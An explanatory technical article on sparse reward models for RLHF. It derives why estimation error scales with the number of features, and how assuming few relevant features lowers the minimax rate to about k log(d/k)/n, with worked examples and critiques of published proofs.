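# Sparse reward models: how assuming that few features drive preferences reduces estimation error

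## What is a sparse reward model?

A reward model is a function, learned from human comparisons, that scores a language model's responses. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and developers fit the function so that its scores explain these choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards responses that score well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set out the version of this method that much later work adopted.

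A sparse reward model scores a response with a weighted sum of many features and assumes that all but a few of the weights are zero. A language model can easily produce hundreds or thousands of features for each response, but each feature adds a weight to estimate from human comparisons, which take time and money to collect. If most of the weights are zero, fewer comparisons may be enough to estimate the rest.

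### From a human choice to a loss

Suppose a person compares responses A and B, whose scores are $r(A)$ and $r(B)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the person prefers A with probability

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{r(A)}$ turns the first form into the second, the logistic curve. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives it a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The model has to be probabilistic because people disagree. InstructGPT's labellers, for example, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

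Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, with Bradley and Terry formalising it in 1952. They also describe it as a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed utility plus a random disturbance and the chooser takes the option with the larger total. Gumbel disturbances produce the Bradley–Terry model, while Gaussian disturbances produce the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, treat both models as cases of $P(A \succ B)=F\big((r(A)-r(B))/\sigma\big)$, where $F$ is an increasing function with $F(t)=1-F(-t)$ and $\sigma$ sets how noisy the choices are.

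A feature map $\phi$ turns the prompt and response into a vector of $d$ numbers. A linear head then multiplies each number by its reward weight and adds the results to get the score, $r=\langle\theta,\phi\rangle$. For language models, the feature map is usually the model without its last layer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the default architecture as a small linear layer on the final hidden state, often taken at the last token of the response.

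InstructGPT's developers trained the feature map and the head together. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) holds the feature map fixed for its analysis, so that only $\theta$ is unknown, and the theory of sparse reward models does the same. The theorems therefore cover a linear head on a frozen network and apply to full fine-tuning only by analogy.

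Write $x$ for the features of the chosen response minus the features of the rejected one. With $\sigma=1$, the Bradley–Terry loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

$$\ell(\theta)=\log\left(1+e^{-\langle\theta,x\rangle}\right).$$

Minimising the average of this loss over the dataset gives the maximum-likelihood weights. The procedure is simply logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it.

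### One comparison by hand

Suppose each response has a score from 0 to 1 on four features: accuracy, warmth, length and use of headings. The true weights are $\theta^*=(2,0,-1,0)$, so labellers like accuracy, dislike length and don't care about the other two. Response A has features $(0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.5)$ and response B has $(0.4, 0.8, 0.3, 0.5)$.

A then scores $2\times0.9-0.6=1.2$, and B scores $2\times0.4-0.3=0.5$. The gap of 0.7 gives A a 67% chance of being picked under Bradley–Terry (76% under Thurstone–Mosteller with $\sigma=1$). The loss at the true weights is 0.40 if the labeller picks A and 1.10 if the labeller picks B.

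The difference vector for a pick of A is $x=(0.5,-0.6,0.3,0)$, and one step of gradient descent from the true weights adds a multiple of $0.33x$ to them, which is roughly $(0.17,-0.20,0.10,0)$. The largest change is to the weight on warmth, whose true value is zero, and it occurs only because the winning response was colder. The weight on length also moves in the wrong direction. A pick of B would produce a change in the opposite direction that is twice as large but half as likely, so the changes cancel on average. They don't cancel exactly in a finite dataset, so ordinary fitting leaves some error in almost every weight, whether or not the feature is relevant.

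### What a comparison can reveal

The probability depends only on $r(A)-r(B)$, so adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Comparisons therefore can't show how good a response is in absolute terms, and the zero point has to be set by convention. InstructGPT's developers shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero before reinforcement learning began. Individual features cancel in the same way. A and B use headings equally, so comparing them gives no information about the weight on headings, and a feature that describes only the prompt cancels out of every pair. The unit of the scores is also arbitrary, since doubling all the scores and $\sigma$ together leaves every choice probability unchanged. Shah and colleagues fix the unit by taking $\sigma$ as known.

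A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. It usually carries much less about the weights, because part of the outcome is noise. Shah and colleagues proved that, in a setting where every item has its own score, the error shrinks at the same rate with numerical ratings as with comparisons, apart from constant factors. The choice between the two then depends on how noisy each kind of answer is.

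In the theory, a sample size of $n$ means $n$ independent choices, so pairs drawn from the same ranking shouldn't each count as a full sample. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs but carries at most about 18.5 bits, while 36 independent choices could carry up to 36 bits. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all such pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so the team switched to processing each prompt's pairs as one batch.

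Bradley–Terry is also an assumption, separate from sparsity. It forces preferences into a consistent order, so no set of scores can describe labellers who tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For ten responses, the model has to reproduce 45 pairwise probabilities with nine free numbers. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when the data break the assumption, the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model whose choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The learned reward then depends partly on which pairs the labellers saw.

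### Dimension, support and error

The theory uses four terms. The ambient dimension $d$ is the total number of features. The sparsity level $k$ is the number of features with non-zero reward weights, and the support is the set of those features. The sample size $n$ is the number of labelled comparisons. In the example above, $d=4$, $k=2$, the support consists of accuracy and length, and $n=1$.

To judge an estimate $\hat\theta$, the theory asks how far it misses the true reward gap on each compared pair, and averages the squares. This is the empirical error:

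$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\langle\hat\theta-\theta^*,x_i\rangle^2=(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*),\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_ix_i^\top.$$

Suppose fitting had returned $\hat\theta=(1.5,0.5,-1,0)$ in the example. The estimated gap between A and B would be 0.15 instead of the true 0.7, so the squared error on that pair would be about 0.30. Slightly more than half of the 0.55 difference comes from the spurious weight on warmth.

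The diagonal entries of the Gram matrix $\Sigma$ measure how much each feature differs between the two responses in a pair, and the other entries measure how features differ together. For the pair A and B, the entry for accuracy and warmth is $0.5\times(-0.6)=-0.30$, which is negative because the more accurate response was colder. If that held in every pair, it would be hard to tell from the data whether labellers liked accuracy or disliked warmth. The entry for headings is zero, so an estimate could put a weight of 100 on headings without raising the empirical error. The empirical error covers only the compared pairs, so a low value does not guarantee correct weights, or correct scores for responses unlike those that labellers saw.

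A benchmark for estimators has to say which true weights it has in mind, since a procedure that always answers "all zeros" does perfectly when the truth is all zeros. The minimax error handles this as a game. An analyst first commits to an estimator. An opponent, knowing the choice, picks the true weights on which that estimator does worst. The minimax error is the average error that remains when the analyst has chosen as well as possible:

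$$\inf_{\hat\theta}\ \sup_{\theta^*}\ \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\right].$$

The minimax rate is how the lowest achievable worst-case error scales with $d$, $k$ and $n$, ignoring constant factors. Sparsity limits the worst case to weight vectors with at most $k$ non-zero entries, which lowers the rate from order $d/n$ to order $k\log(d/k)/n$.

### The sparse random utility model

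Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, put these pieces together in the sparse random utility model:

$$P(A \succ B)=F\left(\frac{\langle\theta^*,\phi(A)-\phi(B)\rangle}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \theta^*\ \text{has at most } k \text{ non-zero entries}.$$

The analyst knows the feature map but not the support of $\theta^*$, and possibly not $k$ either. Both the length of $\theta^*$ and the distance between any two feature vectors must stay below fixed constants. Without some such limit, reward gaps could be so large that every choice was practically certain, and the analyst could then infer the sign of a gap but very little about its size.

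Yao and colleagues motivate the idea with the example of a person buying a smartphone. A phone has many attributes, but the decision may depend on price, camera quality and interface design, and hardly at all on where the phone was made. Their second example is a reader who chooses articles by whether they contain a few key words. If the features record whether an article contains each word in a large vocabulary, almost every entry in that reader's weight vector is zero. In a plain-language summary for the conference where the paper appeared, they claim more generally that people usually care about only a few key factors.

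The phone-buyer example is a reasonable intuition, but it supports the sparse model less than it seems to. The buyer is one person making one kind of choice, whereas a reward model pools many labellers over many prompts, so its nonzero weights must cover every feature that any of them systematically responds to. The coordinates of a hidden layer also lack the names that a phone's attributes have.

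Statisticians are working on closely related models. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ranks racehorses with a score that adds an ability term for each horse to a sparse weighted sum of race conditions and past results. The sparsity assumption applies only to the feature weights, not to the ability terms. A reward model must score responses that nobody has compared before, so it has no ability term and its scores depend only on the features.

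### Other meanings of "sparse"

In reinforcement learning, a "sparse reward" is normally one that arrives rarely. For example, an agent in a maze gets a point at the exit and nothing along the way. RLHF for language models usually has this sparsity in time, whether or not the reward weights are sparse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the reward typically comes once for a whole response, while standard reinforcement learning often supplies one at every step.

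Features have sparse activations when any single response has non-zero values on only a few of them, though different responses may use different ones. The article reader's word-indicator features have sparse activations because an article contains only a small part of the vocabulary. The reader's weights are also sparse, but neither kind of sparsity implies the other. For example, a head with twenty non-zero weights can take its input from a hidden layer in which every number is non-zero.

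A third use of "sparse" concerns mistakes in the labels. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) add a correction $\delta_i$ to the reward gap of each comparison $i$ and assume that most corrections are zero, because most labels are correct. The vector of corrections has $n$ entries, one per comparison, while the vector of reward weights has $d$, one per feature. They too penalise the sum of absolute values, but they apply the penalty to the corrections and leave the reward unrestricted. Their method finds suspect labels but does not reduce the number of features.

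(In the ranking literature "sparse" often describes the comparison graph instead, when most pairs of items never meet. Fang and colleagues use the word this way.)

### A running example

The later formulas are illustrated with $d=2{,}048$, $k=20$ and $n=5{,}000$. The value of $d$ is the width of the last hidden layer in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model that Yao and colleagues used in their experiments. The values of $k$ and $n$ are illustrative. We assume that twenty features are relevant, and 5,000 comparisons is a modest number next to the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model dataset.

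In this example, only twenty of the 2,048 weights, just under 1%, are non-zero. The 5,000 answers contain at most 5,000 bits, which is less than two and a half bits per weight even without noise. An analyst who knew the twenty relevant features in advance would have 250 comparisons for each weight to estimate. Without that knowledge, the analyst must use the same answers both to find the twenty features and to estimate their weights.

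## Why does the error grow with the number of features?

Suppose the analyst doesn't assume sparsity and fits all $d$ weights by maximum likelihood. In the simplest dataset to analyse, every pair differs on one feature, by one unit, and there are $n/d$ pairs for each feature. Each weight can then be estimated separately, much like estimating the bias of a coin from $n/d$ flips. If $n/d$ is large and preferences are weak, so that each answer is close to 50:50, the squared error of each weight is about $4d/n$. Each reward gap depends on one weight, so the empirical error is also about $4d/n$.

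The error still grows in proportion to $d/n$ when pairs differ on many features at once, as real pairs do. Each answer then gives information about many weights, but it is only one noisy bit, and the differences on other features make it harder to estimate any one weight from it.

### Curvature and noise

Zhu and colleagues prove this by comparing how sharply the loss curves with how far noise tilts it at the true weights. To follow the argument, fix the order of the responses in each pair before anyone labels it, and let $x_i$ be the features of the first response minus those of the second. (Reversing a pair flips the sign of $x_i$ but leaves $\Sigma$ unchanged.) Let $p_i$ be the true probability that the labeller picks the first response. Define $v_i$ as $1-p_i$ if the labeller does pick it and $-p_i$ otherwise. The gradient of the average loss $\mathcal{L}$ at the true weights is then

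$$g=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,x_i.$$

Each $v_i$ has mean zero, but the terms don't cancel exactly in a finite dataset, so the loss has a nonzero gradient at $\theta^*$ and its minimum lies elsewhere.

How far the estimate lies from the true weights depends on the curvature of the loss. The second derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the reward gap $t$ is $1/(2+e^{t}+e^{-t})$. It falls from 0.25 at a gap of zero to 0.20 at 1 and 0.05 at 3, because a near-certain choice reveals little about the exact size of the gap. If no permitted weights produce a gap larger than $M$, the curvature is at least $\gamma=1/(2+e^{M}+e^{-M})$. For an estimation error of $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta^*$, the loss is therefore at least $\frac{\gamma}{2}\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta$ above its tangent at $\theta^*$.

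The fitted weights minimise the loss, so their loss is no higher than that of the true weights. The rise from curvature can't exceed the fall from the slope:

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta\ \le\ -\langle g,\Delta\rangle\ \le\ \sqrt{g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g}\,\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta}.$$

The second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for an invertible $\Sigma$. Dividing by $\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta}$ and squaring gives

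$$\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta\ \le\ \frac{4}{\gamma^2}\,g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g.$$

The left side is the empirical error, and the right side contains only noise. The $v_i$ are independent with variance $p_i(1-p_i)\le\frac14$, so the covariance of $g$ is at most $\Sigma/4n$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\left[g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g\right]\ \le\ \frac{1}{4n}\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma)=\frac{d}{4n}.$$

The number of features enters the bound here, as the trace of a $d\times d$ identity matrix. If we rotate and rescale the features so that $\Sigma$ is the identity, each of the gradient's $d$ components is an average of $n$ independent terms and has a mean square of at most $1/(4n)$. These mean squares add up to at most $d/(4n)$, and multiplying by $4/\gamma^2$ bounds the expected empirical error by $d/(\gamma^2n)$.

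This calculation doesn't depend on whether a feature matters to labellers. In the running example, 2,028 of the 2,048 features have a true weight of zero. If the features are uncorrelated, those 2,028 account for 99% of the bound. Sparsity offers a way to avoid most of this error.

Zhu and colleagues state the result as a high-probability bound. For any $\lambda>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

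$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\ \le\ C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2},$$

where $\|v\|_A=\sqrt{v^\top Av}$ and $C$ is a constant. They assume Bradley–Terry choices, feature vectors of length at most $L$, and true weights that sum to zero and have length at most $B$. Two scores can then differ by up to $2LB$, which takes the place of $M$ in $\gamma$. (The lemma prints $LB$, but the proof uses $2LB$.) When $\Sigma$ is invertible, $\lambda$ can be zero, and squaring both sides recovers the $d/n$ rate. High confidence costs very little, since $\log(1/\delta)$ is only 6.9 for a failure probability of one in a thousand, compared with $d=2{,}048$.

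Zhu and colleagues also extend the bound to rewards that are not linear in the trained parameters, as when developers fine-tune a whole network. The extended bound has an extra term that depends on the second derivatives of the reward and doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. They leave open how to obtain a bound that goes to zero in that case.

### What the rate means in numbers

In the running example, $d/n=2{,}048/5{,}000\approx0.41$. An empirical error of that size corresponds to a typical error of 0.64 in each reward gap. A true gap of 0.7 gives a 67% chance of being preferred, but the estimated gap could easily be 0.06 or 1.34, which would give a predicted chance of 51% or 79%. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 requires $d/n=0.01$, which takes about 205,000 comparisons.

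These figures leave out the constants, which are not small. With weak preferences and a large sample, the error is closer to $4d/n$, which reaches 0.01 at about 819,000 comparisons. The even looser bound derived above multiplies $d/n$ by $1/\gamma^2\approx26$ if reward gaps never exceed 1, which gives 10.6 for the running example. Setting every weight to zero, without using the labels, would give an error of at most 1, so the bound is useless at 5,000 comparisons. The rate is more useful for describing how the error scales. Doubling the width of the hidden layer doubles the number of comparisons that the bound requires for a given accuracy, even if the labellers' preferences stay the same.

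The error is still of order $d/n$ when labellers do more than choose between two responses, though the constants change. Shah and colleagues show this for picking the best of a fixed, small number of options, and Zhu and colleagues show it for full rankings of $K$ responses, where $n$ is the number of rankings. Zhu and colleagues' bound for the exact ranking likelihood has an extra factor of $K^4$ inside the square root, which they think comes from a loose analysis. In their simulations with three features and rankings of four or nine responses, maximizing the exact likelihood gave a smaller error than splitting each ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT does.

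### Why no other estimator escapes it

The derivation so far covers only one estimator, but Shah and colleagues proved that, in a special case, no estimator can improve on $d/n$ by more than a constant factor. In that case each item has its own score, so $d$ counts items rather than features, and the difference vector contains a 1 for one item, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. They assume that the analyst fixes the pairs in advance, that chains of comparisons connect all the items, and that the scores sum to zero and lie between $-B$ and $B$. They also proved a matching upper bound for maximum likelihood under both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller models.

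The proof of the lower bound reduces estimation to identifying the true weight vector from a list. If an estimate is off by less than half the smallest distance between vectors on the list, the vector nearest to it is the true one. So if the data contain too little information to identify the true vector, no estimate can be that accurate.

With many features, the list can be very long. We can rescale so that $\Sigma$ is the identity and build the list from corners of a small $d$-dimensional cube, chosen so that any two differ in at least a fixed fraction of their coordinates. The Gilbert–Varshamov bound from coding theory guarantees that the largest such list grows exponentially with $d$. Shah and colleagues require a difference in 1% of the coordinates, and for $d=2{,}048$, naming one vector on their list takes about 880 bits.

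If the vectors are close together, the comparisons provide far less information than that. Under Bradley–Terry, when two vectors differ by $\varepsilon^2$ in mean squared reward gap, one comparison provides at most $\varepsilon^2/8$ nats of information to distinguish them (a nat is 1.44 bits). For $\varepsilon^2=0.01$ this is 0.0018 bits, so 5,000 comparisons provide at most about 9 of the 880 bits. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, any method of guessing would therefore pick the wrong vector at least 98% of the time, averaged over the list.

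In general, identifying the right entry on the list takes a number of bits proportional to $d$, while the data provide a number proportional to $n\varepsilon^2$. Identification therefore fails whenever $n\varepsilon^2$ is well below $d$. The largest spacing $\varepsilon$ at which it fails has $\varepsilon^2$ of order $d/n$, so every estimator has a worst-case error of at least order $d/n$.

Every vector on the list has to stay within the limit on the size of the weights, which is only possible if $n$ is large enough. In the setting of Shah and colleagues, $n$ must be at least of order $d^2$. Using the constants in their proof, with Bradley–Terry choices, $B=\sigma=1$ and equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, 2,048 items would need about 8,800 comparisons before the lower bound applied. With the same constants, the lower bound is only about $0.00002\,d/n$, so the theorem shows how the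 error scales but gives very little information about its size.

Zhu and colleagues remark that a similar argument shows their estimation bound is optimal for general features, but they do not write out a separate proof. The cube construction carries over because it relies only on the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. It again requires $n$ to be at least of order $d^2$ when the lengths of features and weights have fixed limits. With fewer comparisons, those limits can keep the error below $d/n$, so the usual statement that the minimax rate is $d/n$ is safest for large samples.

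The $d/n$ rate also applies to the empirical error, not to the error in the weights. Shah and colleagues found that the total squared error in the scores is at best of order $d^2/n$. Each item appears in $2n/d$ comparisons on average, so its squared error is of order $d/n$, and summing over $d$ items gives $d^2/n$. The total error reaches this rate when every pair of items is compared equally often. If the items form a line and each is compared only with its neighbours, the total error is at least of order $d^3/n$, because comparing the two ends means adding up many noisy estimates of the gaps between neighbours. The empirical error remains of order $d/n$ in both designs because it counts only the gaps between items that labellers compared.

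They checked the $d^2/n$ scaling in simulations with Thurstone choices and randomly chosen pairs. The error fell in proportion to $1/n$, and the curves for different numbers of items converged when divided by $d^2$. The factor multiplying $d^2/n$ was between 0 and 9 in all the simulations, so the constants are much less extreme in practice than in the proof.

### Fewer comparisons than features

Each comparison adds one outer product $x_ix_i^\top$ to the Gram matrix $\Sigma$, so its rank can't exceed the number of comparisons, $n$. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the compared pairs differ. When $n$ is smaller than the number of features, $d$, there are directions in which no pair differs, and $\Sigma$ has no inverse.

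This happens in practice. In one experiment, Yao and colleagues trained a linear head on 2,048 frozen features with 800 comparisons, leaving at least 1,248 independent directions in which the weights could change without affecting the reward gap in any compared pair. Headings were such a direction in the four-feature example. With hidden-layer features, such a direction will usually combine many features.

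Weight vectors that differ only along an unobserved direction therefore fit the comparisons equally well, even if they rank two new responses in opposite orders.

The derivation of the upper bound still works if a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the missing directions, replaces $\Sigma^{-1}$. The trace then counts only the observed directions, and the bound on the empirical error becomes

$$\frac{\operatorname{rank}(\Sigma)}{\gamma^2\,n}.$$

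The effective dimension is therefore the rank of the Gram matrix. Zhu and colleagues use the larger $d$ in their theorem, although the same step in their proof gives the rank. Yao and colleagues' lower bound for sparse models also has the rank instead of $d$.

Replacing $d$ with the rank doesn't help much when data are scarce. If the 800 difference vectors are linearly independent, the rank is 800 and $\operatorname{rank}(\Sigma)/n$ equals 1. The ratio is still 1 with 1,500 independent vectors, and it can't fall until there are more than 2,048 comparisons. Up to that point, each comparison adds a new direction to estimate and only one noisy label. The analyst can find weights that produce any set of reward gaps, so maximum likelihood can fit every label, including those that went against the labeller's usual preference. Only the limit on the weights stops the fitted gaps from growing indefinitely.

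The $\lambda$ in the theorem of Zhu and colleagues makes the error measure sensitive to unobserved directions, but it adds no information about them. If the estimate is off by $c$ along one such direction, the squared error in this measure is $\lambda c^2$, while the squared bound includes a term of order $\lambda B^2$. At best, the bound implies that $c$ is at most a constant times $B$, which already follows from the assumption that the weights have length at most $B$.

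The rank can also be smaller than $d$ in a large dataset, for example if one feature duplicates another or describes only the prompt. But the rank counts every direction in which the pairs differ, however slightly. If most of the variation lies in a few directions, an analysis that uses the sizes of the eigenvalues can give an effective dimension much smaller than the rank.

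## How far can sparsity reduce the error?

If an analyst knew which $k$ features matter, they could delete the others and fit the remaining weights by maximum likelihood. The argument for $d$ features would then apply with $k$ in place of $d$, so the expected empirical error would be at most $k/(\gamma^2n)$. In the running example, $k/n$ is 0.004, about a hundredth of $d/n$. *Interplay of minimax estimation and minimax support recovery under sparsity* (2018) uses the same benchmark for sparse linear regression, where the benchmark equals $k$ times the noise variance of a single weight.

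When the support is unknown, the number of candidates is

$$\binom{d}{k}\ \le\ \left(\frac{ed}{k}\right)^k.$$

There are about $6\times10^{47}$ ways to choose 20 features out of 2,048, and specifying one takes 159 bits. Searching for the right features multiplies the benchmark $k/n$ by $\log(d/k)$, so the rate becomes $k\log(d/k)/n$. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2009), in *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over $\ell_q$-balls*, interpret this rate as the logarithm of the number of candidate supports divided by the sample size.

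The logarithm comes from having to choose which features to keep. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and the noise is roughly normal. In units of its own standard deviation, the noise in an irrelevant feature's weight has a mean square of 1. But the twenty largest squares among the 2,028 irrelevant features average about 8.5, and an analyst who keeps the features that seem to matter most is likely to keep some of these features. When $d/k$ is large, the average of the top $k$ squares is close to $2\ln(d/k)$, which is 9.3 here.

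| What the analyst knows | Rate | Value at $n=5{,}000$ | Typical error in a reward gap | Comparisons for a typical error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the weights | $d/n$ | 0.41 | 0.64 | 205,000 |
| At most $k$ weights are non-zero | $k\ln(d/k)/n$ | 0.019 | 0.14 | 9,300 |
| Which $k$ weights are non-zero | $k/n$ | 0.004 | 0.06 | 2,000 |

These figures omit constant factors. Sparsity lowers the rate by a factor of 22, and knowing the relevant features in advance would lower it by a further factor of 4.6. Sparsity also makes the rate depend much less on the size of the network. Doubling the hidden layer to 4,096 features doubles the rate without sparsity, $d/n$, but raises the sparse rate, $k\ln(d/k)/n$, by only 15%. Doubling the number of relevant features, $k$, raises the sparse rate by 70%.

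### Searching every support

The $\ell_0$-constrained estimator is the best-fitting weight vector among all those with at most $k$ non-zero entries:

$$\hat\theta\in\arg\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\theta\|_0\le k,\ \ \|\theta\|_2\le B,$$

where $\|\theta\|_0$ counts the non-zero entries. A direct search would fit one model for each candidate support, so nobody could run it on the running example. Yao and colleagues use it as a theoretical benchmark for the $\ell_1$-regularised estimator, which avoids the search, and prove that it reaches the rate $k\log(d/k)/n$.

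Their proof begins like the one for ordinary maximum likelihood. The true weights satisfy the constraint, so the fitted weights have a loss no higher than theirs. Let $\hat S$ contain every feature with a non-zero weight in either the estimate or the truth. This set has at most $2k$ members, and the estimation error $\Delta$ is zero outside it. Only the noise on those features can therefore affect the result:

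$$\Delta^\top\Sigma\,\Delta\ \le\ \frac{4}{\gamma^2}\,g_{\hat S}^\top\,\Sigma_{\hat S}^{-1}\,g_{\hat S}.$$

Here $g_{\hat S}$ and $\Sigma_{\hat S}$ keep only the entries of the gradient and the Gram matrix indexed by $\hat S$. If $\hat S$ were fixed before the labels were collected, the expected value of the right-hand side would be at most $2k/(\gamma^2n)$, because the trace that gave $d$ in the unrestricted case is now of a matrix with at most $2k$ rows.

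However, the labels determine $\hat S$, and the search tends to pick features whose noise happens to improve the fit. The average noise for a fixed set therefore understates the noise in the chosen set. Yao and colleagues account for this by considering how often the noise could be large on at least one possible set.

Take a fixed set $S$ with at most $2k$ features. Each $v_i$ can take only two values, which lie 1 apart under Bradley–Terry, so large totals are rare. A standard tail inequality for quadratic forms shows that, for any $t>0$,

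$$g_S^\top\Sigma_S^{-1}g_S\ >\ \frac{1}{4n}\left(2k+2\sqrt{2kt}+2t\right)$$

with probability at most $e^{-t}$. The threshold grows roughly in proportion to $t$ once $t$ is large, while the probability of crossing it falls exponentially.

Now consider all the sets that $\hat S$ could be. Each contains the true support and at most $k$ other features, and there are at most $(ed/k)^k$ of them. By the union bound, the probability that the noise crosses the threshold on at least one is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, $(ed/k)^ke^{-t}$. Setting $t=k\ln(d/k)+k+\ln(1/\delta)$ makes this equal to $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the threshold then holds on every set, including the one that the search picks, and

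$$\Delta^\top\Sigma\,\Delta\ \le\ \frac{1}{\gamma^2n}\left(2k+2\sqrt{2kt}+2t\right).$$

For the running example with $\delta=0.05$, $t$ is 116. The term $2k$, which would be present even without a search, is 40, and the other two terms add up to 367. The bound is therefore about ten times $2k/(\gamma^2n)$, because it must hold for about $10^{48}$ sets at once.

Yao and colleagues state the theorem for any choice model whose loss has curvature bounded away from zero, which includes Thurstone–Mosteller. They also assume that $k\le d/2$ and that $\Sigma_S$ is invertible for every set of $k$ to $2k$ features. Features drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy the invertibility condition almost surely if there are at least $2k$ comparisons, but two identical features violate it. The condition is a convenience, since a pseudo-inverse could replace the inverse, as it does in the case without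 sparsity. The corresponding upper bound of Raskutti and colleagues for linear regression requires no condition on the features.

### Why no estimator does better

A rough information count suggests that the logarithm is unavoidable. Identifying one of the $6\times10^{47}$ supports takes 110 nats. If the true reward gaps have a mean square of $\varepsilon^2$, each Bradley–Terry choice provides at most $\varepsilon^2/8$ nats about the weights. For 5,000 choices to provide 110 nats, $\varepsilon^2$ must be at least 0.18. If preferences are weaker than that, no method can reliably identify an arbitrary support.

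The analyst doesn't need to identify the features exactly, though, since missing one out of twenty may add little error. Yao and colleagues therefore apply Fano's inequality to a shorter list of weight vectors, any two of which differ substantially. They can't reuse the list from the unrestricted case, because every entry in its vectors is non-zero.

They take a sparse version of the Gilbert–Varshamov bound from the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023). For $k\le d/8$ there are $M$ vectors of zeros and ones, each with exactly $k$ ones, such that any two differ in at least $k/2$ places and

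$$\ln M\ \ge\ \frac k8\,\ln\left(1+\frac{d}{2k}\right).$$

With $d=2{,}048$ and $k=20$, this guarantees a list of about 19,700 vectors, and naming one takes 14.3 bits.

The argument is simplest when $\Sigma$ is diagonal, meaning that no two features vary together in the compared pairs. Multiplying entry $j$ of every vector on the list by $c/\sqrt{\Sigma_{jj}}$ leaves each zero at zero, so the vectors stay sparse. The mean squared difference between the reward gaps of two vectors is then $c^2$ times the number of places in which they differ. The list was built so that any two vectors differ in at least $k/2$ places, and they differ in at most $2k$ because each has only $k$ non-zero entries. The mean squared difference is therefore between $c^2k/2$ and $2c^2k$.

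The remaining step is to choose $c$. A large value makes the vectors easy to tell apart, while a small one makes confusing them harmless. With $\sigma=1$, Yao and colleagues show that $n$ choices provide at most $n\zeta$ nats for each unit of mean squared difference. The number $\zeta$ depends on the choice model and the largest permitted reward gap, and equals 0.32 for Bradley–Terry with $B=L=1$. (The paper prints 1.99, which doesn't agree with its own definition.) They set

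$$c^2=\frac{1}{64\,\zeta\,n}\,\ln\left(1+\frac{d}{2k}\right).$$

The choices then provide at most $2n\zeta c^2k=\frac{k}{32}\ln(1+d/2k)$ nats, a quarter of the information needed to identify the vector. By Fano's inequality, any method of guessing the vector is wrong at least 68% of the time for these values of $d$ and $k$. As in the unrestricted case, the worst-case error is therefore at least of the order of the squared distance between the vectors, which here is $c^2k$, of order $k\log(d/k)/n$.

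This calculation needs $k\ge7$. For smaller $k$, Yao and colleagues use vectors with a single non-zero entry of either sign. They count $2^{\operatorname{rank}(\Sigma)}$ such vectors when there are only $2\operatorname{rank}(\Sigma)$, but that is still enough for the argument.

The vectors must also have length at most $B$, which again requires a minimum sample size. If feature differences have length at most 1, the average diagonal entry of $\Sigma$ is at most $1/2{,}048$, so even small reward gaps require fairly large weights. With $B=L=\sigma=1$ and $k=20$, the theorem's condition requires at least 8,000 comparisons. The running example has 5,000, so the theorem doesn't formally cover it.

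### Correlated features and a gap in the proof

Yao and colleagues state the lower bound for any Gram matrix whose rank is at least $8k$, whether or not it is diagonal. To handle the general case, they build the sparse list in the coordinates defined by the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ and rotate it back into the original features. The rotation preserves the distances the proof uses, but in general doesn't preserve sparsity.

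A vector that is sparse in the eigenvector coordinates of $\Sigma$ can still put weight on many features. For example, if accuracy and length vary equally and are positively correlated in the data, one eigenvector is proportional to $(1,1)$ and the other to $(1,-1)$, so a vector with one non-zero entry in these coordinates puts weight on both features. With 2,048 hidden-layer features, a single eigenvector will usually involve nearly all of them.

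The vectors on the rotated list can then have far more than $k$ non-zero weights, which puts them outside the $k$-sparse class that the theorem covers. The published proof establishes the lower bound for a diagonal Gram matrix but not for a general one.

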